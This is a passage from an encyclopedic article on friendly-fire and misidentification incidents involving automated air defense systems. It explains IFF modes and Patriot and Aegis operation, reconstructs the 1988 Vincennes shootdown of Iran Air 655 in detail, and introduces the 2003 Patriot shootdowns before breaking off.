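# Fratricide and Misidentification by Automated Air Defense Systems

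## How an air defense crew identifies and engages an aircraft

An automated air defense system links radars, computers and missiles so that a small crew can find, sort and shoot down attacking aircraft and missiles within minutes. Crews have also shot down aircraft that posed no threat. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen, after the batteries' computers reported incoming missiles.

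Fratricide occurs when a force's weapons kill its own or allied personnel, so the term covers the 2003 losses but not the civilian deaths in 1988. The airliner and the Tornado were both misidentified, meaning that a person, a machine or both treated each aircraft as something it was not.

A crew with advanced sensors can still shoot down an airliner or an ally, mostly because of problems in the steps between a radar echo and a decision to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the Aegis combat system on the ship that shot down the airliner performed as designed and collected accurate data, so faulty radar does not explain that case.

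### The two systems

Aegis controls a warship's sensors and weapons. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a centralized, automated system built around the SPY radar, which can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time. Aegis defends the ship and accompanying vessels against air, surface and submarine threats. The crew works in the combat information center, a room of consoles and large shared displays. On *Vincennes*, one operator interrogated aircraft for their identity and another passed track information over the internal voice circuits. Officers assembled the air picture and advised the captain, who made the decision to fire.

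Patriot is a mobile land system that protects troops and important sites from aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. *Patriot*, a reference page by the Washington research institute CSIS, lists 18 countries that operate it or have agreed to buy it. A battery has one radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter that is the only crewed part of the battery. The tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules for firing, the tactical control assistant carries out the launch, and a communications operator monitors messages to and from headquarters and other batteries. One level up, a tactical director and an assistant coordinate several batteries from the battalion's command shelter, according to the US Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*.

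### From echo to track

When an unknown aircraft flies toward one of these crews, the radar picks up its echo and the computer opens a track, a record of one moving object's number, position, speed and altitude. *Vincennes* detected Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, when the airliner had climbed to only 900 feet, and the ship's system assigned a track number seconds later. Interference may also produce a false track, which is a track for an object that does not exist. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defense systems, traces the loss of the F-18 to a false track of a ballistic missile.

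A crew has little time between detecting an aircraft and deciding whether to fire. At 380 knots, roughly the airliner's speed just before the missiles hit, an aircraft travels just over six nautical miles a minute. A crew that detects it 47 miles away and wants to decide before it comes within 10 miles has about six minutes. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

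A radar measures where an object is and, from successive measurements, how it moves. The crew needs other sources to determine an aircraft's type, nationality and intent, because motion is a poor guide to them. The 1988 investigation into the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 recorded that Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots, a range that includes the airliner's speed. In endorsing the report, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this remained a matter for human judgment.

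### Identification friend or foe

US doctrine defines identification as determining whether an unknown contact is friendly or hostile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) separates positive from procedural identification. Positive identification uses evidence such as the aircraft's point of origin, appearance, electronic emissions or answer to a coded challenge. In procedural identification, a crew presumes an aircraft friendly while it keeps to the prescribed routes, heights and times, and may presume it hostile if it departs from them and nothing else identifies it. Crews can also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying with it, which the Joint Chiefs call "guilt by association".

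The coded challenge is called identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator beside the radar sends a radio question on 1,030 megahertz, and a transponder in the aircraft sends a coded reply on 1,090 megahertz. European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) recounts that the Royal Air Force fielded one of the first such systems because its coastal radars could not distinguish British from German aircraft. The principle has changed little since then. Civil air traffic control grew out of the same technology, so an airliner's transponder also replies to a warship's interrogator, but only in some of the codes.

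Operators call these codes "modes". The table is based on RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe*, Lumistar's *Understanding Aviation Transponder Modes Explained* and European Security & Defence.

| Mode | Users | What the reply carries | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | A short code for the type of mission | No |
| 2 | Military | A four-digit code for the unit or the individual aircraft | No |
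| 3 (civil name: A) | Military and civil | A four-digit code assigned by air traffic control | No |
| C | Military and civil | Altitude | No |
| S | Mainly civil | A permanent address unique to the aircraft, plus flight data | No |
| 4 | Military | A valid answer to an encrypted challenge | Yes |
| 5 | Military | Encrypted identity, position and other data | Yes |

Airliners use Modes 3, C and S. Flight 655 was replying in Mode 3 with the code 6760, which the tower at Bandar Abbas had told its pilot to set. A Mode 3 reply is consistent with an airliner but doesn't prove that the aircraft is one, because military aircraft also use Mode 3 and anyone can set the code. The Chairman wrote in his endorsement that an attacker might reply in Mode 3, or not reply at all, to hide its identity.

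Encryption makes a reply much harder to fake, so a correct reply in Mode 4 or 5 is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. IFF has no reply that means "enemy", and a missing reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Enemy aircraft lack the codes for an encrypted reply, but so do airliners and other neutral aircraft, and a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong settings. The interrogating battery may also be at fault. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed without its crew knowing, most likely because it lost power, and that the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes that all coalition aircraft were then using.

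Mode 5 reduces some of these failures. Its codes change every few seconds, while Mode 4 codes changed once a day, and it works at longer range. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes lethal interrogation, in which the shooter sends a last challenge just before firing that can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby. The assessment also found that both Patriot and Aegis still needed to improve their use of it. NATO withdrew its certification of Mode 4 on 30 June 2020, which left Mode 5 as the alliance's standard. However, a transponder that isn't working still cannot reply, and airliners have no Mode 5 equipment.

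### Classification and threat assessment

After the system has tracked an unknown aircraft and queried it by IFF, the crew or the computer must decide what the object is and whose it is. Patriot's computer does much of this work. It recognizes hostile missiles by comparing a track's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. According to the Ministry of Defence, one of those characteristics is the lack of an IFF response. A friendly aircraft with a failed transponder therefore can't identify itself by IFF, and its lack of a response also makes it a closer match to the criteria for a threat.

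Misclassification occurs when a machine puts a track in the wrong category. Misidentification is the broader term and also covers people who misjudge correct data. The Patriot computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens air defense radars, and the crew accepted the label. On *Vincennes*, an operator misidentified the airliner as an F-14.

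The Joint Chiefs of Staff name Aegis ships and Patriot among the systems that can identify tracks automatically. They write that this function can reduce the crew's workload and speed up identification in crowded and fast-moving situations. They also warn that it can lead to mistaken identification, friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or protection for an enemy that the system has labeled a friend.

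The crew then has to judge whether the object is a threat, using information from outside the radar. It can check where the aircraft took off, whether it is on a civil airway, whether it is emitting the signals of a fighter's radar, and whether a scheduled flight is due. It can also call the aircraft on the distress frequencies. Most of these clues are ambiguous in the same way as IFF. Radio silence may mean that the pilot is hostile or is listening to another frequency. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, which was both a civil airport and a military airfield.

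A battery cut off from its headquarters has fewer clues to an aircraft's identity. The British inquiry thought the Patriot crew would probably have recognized the Tornado as friendly with a better view of the wider air picture. The crew could reach its battalion only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

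### Permission, launch and abort

A crew that believes it faces an enemy still needs permission to fire. Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when a unit may fire. Engagement authority is the right to order or permit a shot, and the term also refers to the level of command that holds that right. In US doctrine, the authority starts with the joint force commander, who may delegate it to the area air defense commander and, through that commander, to regional and sector commanders. The more limited commit authority allows a unit to prepare an engagement, for example by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile unit to track the target, but firing requires a further decision.

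Unit commanders always keep the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so the way a system classifies an aircraft can affect whose approval is needed to fire. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the battery could treat it as an attack on itself and fire under the self-defense rules. The captain of *Vincennes* also had a duty to protect his ship, but he told his superior command that he intended to fire, and it agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first.

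After the order to fire, a Patriot computer sends the launch command to a chosen launcher by fiber-optic cable or radio. The radar finds the missile in flight, the computer steers it toward the target, and in the last phase the missile's own seeker helps guide it. In Hawley's account of the decision cycle, an operator can still abort the missile in flight. There is little time to do so. On *Vincennes*, two missiles launched 17 seconds after the firing key was turned and hit 21 seconds later.

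### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation

The operating mode determines how much of this sequence people carry out. Hawley describes a continuum from manual control, in which human operators perform most or all of the task, to full autonomy, in which they cannot intervene. Patriot has two modes between these extremes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, so a shot goes ahead if the crew hesitates or fails to notice what is happening.

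In automatic mode, the crew's work becomes a form of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches the machine and intervenes when needed, but doesn't operate it directly. Even Hawley, who is critical of how the Army used the mode, agrees that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for people to take part in directly. He objects that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence the computer's logic while it runs. He also calls that logic brittle, meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Such situations are common in the lower airspace where Patriot works, because aircraft of all kinds fly there.

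A Patriot crew can automate identification as well as firing. The US Army's 1987 field manual on the system lists automatic and semi-automatic modes for engagement and, separately, automatic and manual modes for identification. A crew may therefore approve every shot by hand while relying on the computer to identify the target. This is partly why published descriptions of Patriot vary. CSIS calls its engagements nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision left to people, while Hawley considers the operator in semi-automatic mode very much part of the control loop, and these descriptions can both be accurate. The value of human approval depends on whether the crew has the time, information and inclination to question the computer's identification. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, makes crews less likely to question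 it.

Warships have comparable settings. The US Navy's *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text, describes a ship self-defense system other than Aegis that either recommends an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode, fires by itself. The division of labor on *Vincennes* in 1988 was more traditional. The computers calculated the airliner's position, altitude and speed and displayed them on the consoles, people judged what it was, and the captain turned the firing key. In the Patriot battery that destroyed the Tornado, the computer had already classified the object, and the crew had about a minute to question that classification.

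## The USS Vincennes shootdown of Iran Air 655

*Vincennes* tracked Flight 655 for seven minutes and eight seconds before the first missile hit it. The ship's computers recorded the radar data, the IFF replies and most of the buttons that operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense investigation, compared these recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily from takeoff and replying only with its civilian code, but many of the crew remembered it replying with a military code and descending toward the ship.

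General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed Fogarty's findings. They agreed that the ship's captain, Will Rogers, had acted reasonably on the information he had, but disagreed about which of his crew's mistakes had mattered.

### What the crew expected

During their war, Iran and Iraq both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf, and the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers there in 1987. After Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS *Stark* that May, the United States revised its rules of engagement to specify that American captains need not wait for an attacker to shoot first.

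*Vincennes* joined the force in May 1988. Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during a battle with American ships on 18 April, and at least one F-14 moved to the airfield on 25 June and flew daily patrols from there until 2 July. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account from the Navy's history office, no intelligence showed that Iran had fitted its F-14s with anti-ship missiles, but analysts thought it possible.

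The crew had trained mainly to respond to attacks. It had left a fleet exercise early to deploy and had missed two further exercises designed for the Gulf. The Los Angeles Times' *No Precedent for Airbus's Approach* reported that ships bound for the Gulf prepared mostly for situations earlier ships had met there, such as mines and the attack on *Stark*. In one exercise off the Philippines, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among ordinary traffic, but it relied mainly on encrypted Mode 4 replies, which cannot distinguish an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner.

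Rogers had also moved his most trusted air defense officer to a seat beside his own, as his adviser on the air picture. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying for the job, took the ship's regular post of anti-air warfare coordinator. The adviser also spoke for the ship on the radio net to the task force commander, which left him less time to examine the radar data. Crist concluded that the change had removed a check on the reports from the consoles.

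### The gun battle

On the morning of 3 July, the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* saw 13 Iranian gunboats near merchant ships at the western approach to the Strait of Hormuz. *Vincennes* sent its helicopter to watch them. At 06:15Z (Greenwich time), the helicopter's crew reported that one group of boats had fired on it. *Vincennes* steamed toward the boats at high speed and took control of *Montgomery* on the way. When the boats appeared to close on the two ships, Rogers asked for permission to fire. He received it at 06:41 and opened fire at 06:43. Flight 655 took off four minutes later.

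The battle continued throughout the airliner's flight. At 06:50, a shell jammed in the forward gun, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. Books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles in the combat information center. Rogers considered the boats the more immediate danger and kept his display on them, so he depended on others for information about the aircraft.

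### The seven minutes

The table sets data from the ship's tapes beside the crew's actions and reports at about the same time.

| Time (Z) | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) | The crew's actions and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | – | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
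| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | The supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | The adviser tells the task force that the ship intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that the aircraft may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | USS *Sides*, a frigate nearby, sends a last warning |
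| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 | An operator has begun reporting that the aircraft is descending; Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05 |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | The first missile launches |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | The first missile hits |

The evidence for the climb is strong. The altitude measured by the ship's radar and the altitude reported by the airliner's transponder in Mode C both rose throughout. Sailors on *Sides* also remembered watching the aircraft climb. Its speed increased, as the crew reported, but steadied at about 380 knots in the last minute. Fogarty recorded that an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots.

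The missiles killed all 290 people aboard. At 07:19, the crew reported that it had shot down an F-14. The task force learned later that day that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai.

### The unanswered warnings

The crew first called the aircraft at 06:49, when it was 40 miles away, on the military distress frequency. Fogarty's summary lists five warnings on that frequency and four on the international distress frequency, while Cox counts seven and three. The task force's briefing for arriving ships stated that airliners would not answer on the military frequency. The pilot could therefore have heard at most the three or four calls on the international frequency.

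Fogarty thought the pilot probably heard none of the warnings. The flight was short, and during the climb the pilot had to talk to both the approach controllers and the control center in Tehran. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* points out that even if he was listening, he might not have known the calls were for him. The warnings addressed an "unidentified aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14" on a certain course and speed. According to the Navy's later report to the International Civil Aviation Organization, only one call was unmistakably meant for Flight 655. *Sides* sent it about 40 seconds before the missiles launched, and it included the aircraft's transponder code.

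The Vincennes crew couldn't easily reach the pilot through air traffic control. American ships in the Gulf had one VHF radio each, tuned to the distress frequency, and retuning it could take an hour or more. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways flight nearly collided with another airliner after turning as a different American warship had directed.

Silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility, but the Vincennes crew had reasons to take it more seriously. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A few minutes earlier, an Iranian P-3 patrol plane about 64 miles to the west had answered a challenge and promised to stay away. Crowe counted the unanswered warnings among the main reasons for the decision to fire, and he called the airliner's failure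 to monitor the distress frequency and reply significantly negligent. Fogarty criticized the warnings as ambiguous.

### How the airliner became an F-14

The first error came from a task force order to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which an operator on *Vincennes* followed as the airliner crossed the coast. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, so the label was certain to cover airliners. It meant the crew needed evidence to treat the aircraft as civilian, and such evidence was scarce. The label didn't by itself permit them to fire, because the rules of engagement still required positive identification or grounds for self-defense.

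The identification supervisor, who operated the IFF equipment, checked the airline schedule. Flight 655 had taken off 27 minutes late, so its departure did not match the listed time. Cox adds that the room was dark and that the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai caused further confusion.

The second error was the report of a military IFF code. At about 06:50, the supervisor announced over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was replying in Mode 2 with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner's transponder had no Mode 2. The ship's main computer, which matched IFF replies to tracks, recorded only the civilian code 6760. The supervisor had read the code from a separate device, the remote control indicator, which could show replies that the computer had not matched to a track.

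This device received replies from a particular area, which the operator set with a "range gate". Selecting a track placed the gate over the aircraft, but the gate did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The supervisor selected the airliner over Bandar Abbas and left the gate there for almost 90 seconds. During that time, the device could pick up any military transponder at the airfield. Replies from aircraft on the ground would normally be hard to receive at that distance, but that day layers of air near the surface bent radio signals along the sea and carried them farther than usual. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a parked F-14, F-4 or C-130.

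No recording confirms this explanation, but it fits the weather and the settings on the tapes, and it explains why the code never returned. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the officers over the voice circuits, challenged the aircraft again after the report and received only a Mode 3 reply. He still told other ships that the track was an F-14, and another operator labeled it an F-14 on the large displays.

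Several people also remembered hearing a report of an F-14 from the ship's signals intelligence room, which would have made the identification seem to come from two sources. Fogarty thought the alert had probably come from that room. Crist noted that its staff denied raising it and traced the identification to the supervisor.

Rogers and his adviser also considered the aircraft's position in the airway suspicious. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the center of the 20-mile-wide airway, and Rogers believed that airliners in the Gulf normally kept to the centerline. The large display in front of the adviser showed the airway as a single line, so an aircraft well inside the airway could appear to be outside it.

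At about 06:51, some three minutes before the firing key was turned, one officer correctly suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. He had watched it climb slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, and he jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air traffic, to Rogers and the adviser. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but nobody asked the officer for his reasons or assigned anyone to check. Crowe found that no one else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

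Two sailors on *Sides*, about 18 miles away, also recalled judging the aircraft to be a regular civilian flight and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain, Commander David Carlson, decided that the aircraft was no threat to his ship because of its course, its lack of radar emissions, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner but did not report this because he assumed that *Vincennes*, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture. Carlson's judgment shows that the available data could support the right conclusion, but his decision was easier because the aircraft was passing his ship and flying toward Rogers's.

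### The reports of descent

According to Fogarty, the altitudes Rogers received were correct until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began to report, wrongly, that it was descending. He spoke in every gap on the voice circuit because he feared the officers were "forgetting about the guy coming in", and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Other operators also remembered altitudes that the tapes contradict.

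| Operator | What the operator remembered | What the tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who first labeled the track | 12,000 feet at 25 miles, then falling | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, climbing |
| Air controller | 7,700 feet at 15 miles | 11,000 feet, climbing |
| Identification supervisor | 7,800 feet and 445 knots, descending, shortly before launch | 12,000 feet and 380 knots, climbing |
| Tactical information coordinator | 10,000 feet at 10 miles, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |

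Some of these memories probably formed after the shot. Several operators said the airliner was at 7,800 feet just before launch, and the ship's report on the engagement repeated that figure. Fogarty noted that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell. The investigators also couldn't replay the spoken reports that the airliner was descending. The list of circuits the ship recorded that day includes its external radio nets but not the internal circuit on which the coordinator spoke.

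The crew also had the correct altitude figures. The warnings it broadcast to the aircraft gave the plane's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Some crew members later remembered the aircraft descending at ranges where their colleagues had been reporting a climb.

The layout of the displays made such contradictions hard to notice. Rogers and his senior officers worked from four screens, each 42 inches square, that showed the position, course, speed and identity of tracks. The screens couldn't show altitude in real time, so officers had to read it from a small display on a console. That display gave only the current altitude, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an officer had to remember an earlier figure and compare the two. Rogers didn't normally use his own small display, because he thought his operators read theirs better.

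His adviser had the same data in front of him and passed on the reports of descent without checking them. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and that he had no reason to doubt operators he knew to be reliable. Crist criticized him for this more sharply than he criticized anyone else on the ship. The circuit also made careful reporting difficult. It was meant for a few coordinators, but many other stations had joined it, and the crew had to switch between two channels as the sound deteriorated.

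The anti-air warfare coordinator had trouble with his console as well. To authorize the missiles, he had to answer the prompt "select weapon" by pressing the button for the Standard missile. He pressed the wrong button five times in about a minute and found the right one three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. Meanwhile, the missile system operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times without effect, because the coordinator had not finished the authorization. These mistakes did not cause the misidentification and, if anything, delayed the shot. But while the coordinator struggled with the firing sequence, he could contribute little to checking the aircraft's identity.

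### Two explanations for the false altitudes

Fogarty could not reconcile the testimony with the tapes, so he asked the Navy for medical advice. A psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived in Bahrain after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person unconsciously distorts incoming data to fit a situation they already expect. On this account, the Mode 2 report convinced the tactical information coordinator that an F-14 was approaching. An F-14 that ignored warnings and flew toward an American ship during a battle was presumably attacking, and so might well descend. Under stress, he reported the descent he expected. He also considered the anti-air warfare coordinator weak and inexperienced and took on a leading role himself, so others accepted what he said.

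The idea explains the direction of the errors, since the operators in the table all remembered an aircraft that was lower or more threatening than the real one. It also explains why the crew gave so little weight to the second IFF challenge and the call of "possible COMAIR". It explains the numbers much less precisely, and it doesn't explain why the coordinator, who had believed since 06:50 that the aircraft was an F-14, reported the altitude correctly for more than three minutes afterward.

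Fogarty suggested a simpler mechanism for the last reports. The coordinator may have read out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or he may have confused the two figures on his display. This fits well with Crist's account that the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate produced by misreading miles of range as thousands of feet of altitude. The coordinator remembered a steady 11,000 feet between 15 and 11 miles, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. The supposed descent therefore began where the range in miles matched his last correct altitude in thousands of feet. Confusing the figures is also compatible with scenario fulfillment, because a man who expected a descent would be less likely to question one.

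The rival explanation is that the airliner's original track number was reassigned to another aircraft. American and allied ships shared their tracks over a radio data link called Link 11. The computer on *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474. At about 06:48, *Sides* reported the same aircraft as 4131. The computer matched both numbers to one aircraft and correctly kept 4131 and dropped 4474, which left 4474 free for another track. At about 06:51, the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the southeast. Anyone on *Vincennes* who then asked for data on 4474 would receive the course, speed and altitude of the wrong aircraft.

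Rogers later argued that this had happened. In her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) tested his account by using regression and correlation to compare the recorded altitudes, ranges and speeds with those the witnesses remembered. She concluded that the data supported him and that the crew's main failure was confusing two aircraft. In her view, the crew lacked negative feedback, meaning signals that reveal an error and bring a system back under control, and stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the same school written more than five years after the shootdown, examines the swapped numbers as one possible reason for the confusion over whether the airliner was climbing.

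Cox accepts the explanation outright. He writes that Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of a Navy jet returning to its carrier.

Fogarty had rejected a "track crossover" because the tapes never showed two aircraft sharing the number 4131. That doesn't rule out Rogers's argument, which requires only that a person used the old number after the computer had correctly given it to another aircraft.

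The tapes offer some support for that. At about 06:52, an operator on *Vincennes* selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the computer showed an aircraft at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots, but the identification supervisor remembered 445 knots, another operator remembered 450, and the ship's report after the engagement gave 445. Fogarty did not explain these speeds, which could have come from a glance at the wrong track.

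The theory has gaps too. It can't explain the F-14 label, which the crew applied before *Manchester* reused the number. It also doesn't easily fit the coordinator's final reports. The computer dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator had selected it, so it was gone by about 06:53:45, just when the false altitudes began to reach Rogers. The coordinator also remembered that the number had changed to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, so he apparently knew the new one. The full readout for 4474 would have shown a range of 110 miles, which should have looked wrong to anyone following an aircraft 20 miles away. Finally, the single recorded altitude doesn't establish that the distant aircraft was descending.

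The recordings do not show whether Rogers himself asked about 4474, because the analysts could not extract his console actions or those of his adviser and the tactical action officer, who was directing the gun battle. The two explanations may apply to different reports. Swapped track numbers fit the speeds that several operators remembered and perhaps the earlier impressions of a descent at a range of 25 to 20 miles. The coordinator's last reports fit better with the other explanation, that he already expected an attack and confused range with altitude.

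### Whether the false altitudes mattered

Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake but doubted that it changed the outcome. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of descent and the decision to fire, and the last report came after the decision. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked the ship. Rogers testified that altitude was one piece of information among many. Crowe put more weight on conditions that Rogers could not control: the gun battle, the aircraft's takeoff from a military airfield, its steady approach, its lack of identifying radar emissions, its failure to answer warnings, and the short time available. He also thought that the F-14 label made little difference, since without it the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

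Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent toward the ship "may have been pivotal". He considered the decreasing altitude, increasing speed and closing course the most important things Rogers had been told as the aircraft came within 10 miles.

The sequence of events partly supports Crist's view. Rogers already had conditional permission to fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, and his adviser wanted him to use it. He waited because the ship's sensors had detected no fighter radar. Over the next minute and a half, the aircraft came closer and remained silent, and the reports of descent were the main new evidence of an attack. Crowe's argument is still persuasive, because Rogers believed he had to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, and it was seconds from that point whatever its altitude. If Crowe is right, the order to label every track from Iran as an assumed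 enemy becomes more important, because an aircraft with that label could be fired on with little further evidence.

Fogarty's opinion falls between the two. He wrote that the coordinator's reports could have influenced the decision, and he called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. He added that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the information generated by the ship's computer, which showed an aircraft climbing along an airway and replying with a civilian code. But the computer also contained the mistaken "assumed enemy" and F-14 labels that operators had entered. A captain who looked only at the large displays would have seen the false label and no altitude. He would have had to look at the small display on his console to see the accurate data.

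### Later criticism of the official account

The version of the investigation that the Pentagon released in 1988 omitted several findings. One was that *Vincennes* had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle. Two of its radio warnings to the airliner had described the ship as operating in international waters. Crowe said the same at a press conference soon afterward, and Cox notes that Crowe later admitted the mistake. The public version also left out *Manchester*'s reuse of the number 4474. It still mentioned the operator who had selected that track at a range of 110 miles, so readers could see that a second aircraft had held the number but not why.

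The ship's position affects who was responsible for the battle. Crowe mainly blamed Iran, because he held that its boats had started the fighting and that it had then let an airliner take off into the battle. The rules of engagement allowed an American ship to pursue an attacker into Iranian waters if the attacker still posed an imminent threat. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules correctly.

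Cox gives a less favorable account. The boats were in Iranian waters, were not attacking neutral ships at the time, and had fired only a short burst ahead of the helicopter, probably as a warning. Earlier that morning, Rogers had taken the ship 50 miles from its assigned station, and a superior had ordered him back. When the helicopter reported fire, he reversed course again and crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, didn't know where the ship was when he approved the attack on the boats. Film from a camera team aboard shows confusion and cheering among the crew. Other captains in the area believed Rogers's aggressiveness had created the situation in which he then had to decide.

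This criticism weakens the claim that circumstances alone left the crew short of time, though it doesn't alter the evidence about the IFF code or the altitude. Crowe observed that the long range of the Aegis radar is much less useful near an airfield on land, because an aircraft may take off only minutes away. Rogers put the ship in that position by pursuing the boats, which also gave the crew a battle to fight at the same time.

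Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action, and Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. Iran still considers the shootdown deliberate and a war crime, although it settled its case against the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1996.

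## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Between those dates, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Patriot's computers had misidentified friendly aircraft, and the crews had little other information to check the identifications against. By then the Army relied on an automatic mode that it had once told crews not to use. On *Vincennes*, by contrast, the operators misidentified the airliner even though the ship's computer held data that contradicted them.

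### The origins of automatic mode

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley, who began working on the system in the late 1970s, that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard. Safeguard was the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, and the Army deployed it briefly in the 1970s. Once it had permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a system meant to meet the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, and a warhead that got through would have done far more damage than a wasted interceptor. Patriot operates much lower, in airspace used by aircraft of every kind.

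Some people in the Army nevertheless wanted automatic mode to be Patriot's normal way of operating. Hawley took part in studies of the system from the late 1970s until the Army first fielded it in January 1984. The early work supported the view that the engagement logic was too brittle to use against aircraft, so the Army at first instructed Patriot units not to use automatic mode. Patriot kept the mode because Safeguard had already supplied the logic and because a mostly automated defense might have been useful in some Cold War emergencies.

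Patriot's mission changed when upgrades, beginning in 1988, gave it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scuds. Semi-automatic mode could not keep up with such fast and complex engagements, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley heard of several occasions when classification errors nearly led to fratricide, but Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war.

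The Army came out of the war with great confidence in Patriot, although critics disputed its record. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the Army first claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it engaged, and later reduced the claim to 24 destroyed warheads. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied video of 28 engagements and found no destroyed warheads. A congressional study put the number of successes between zero and four.

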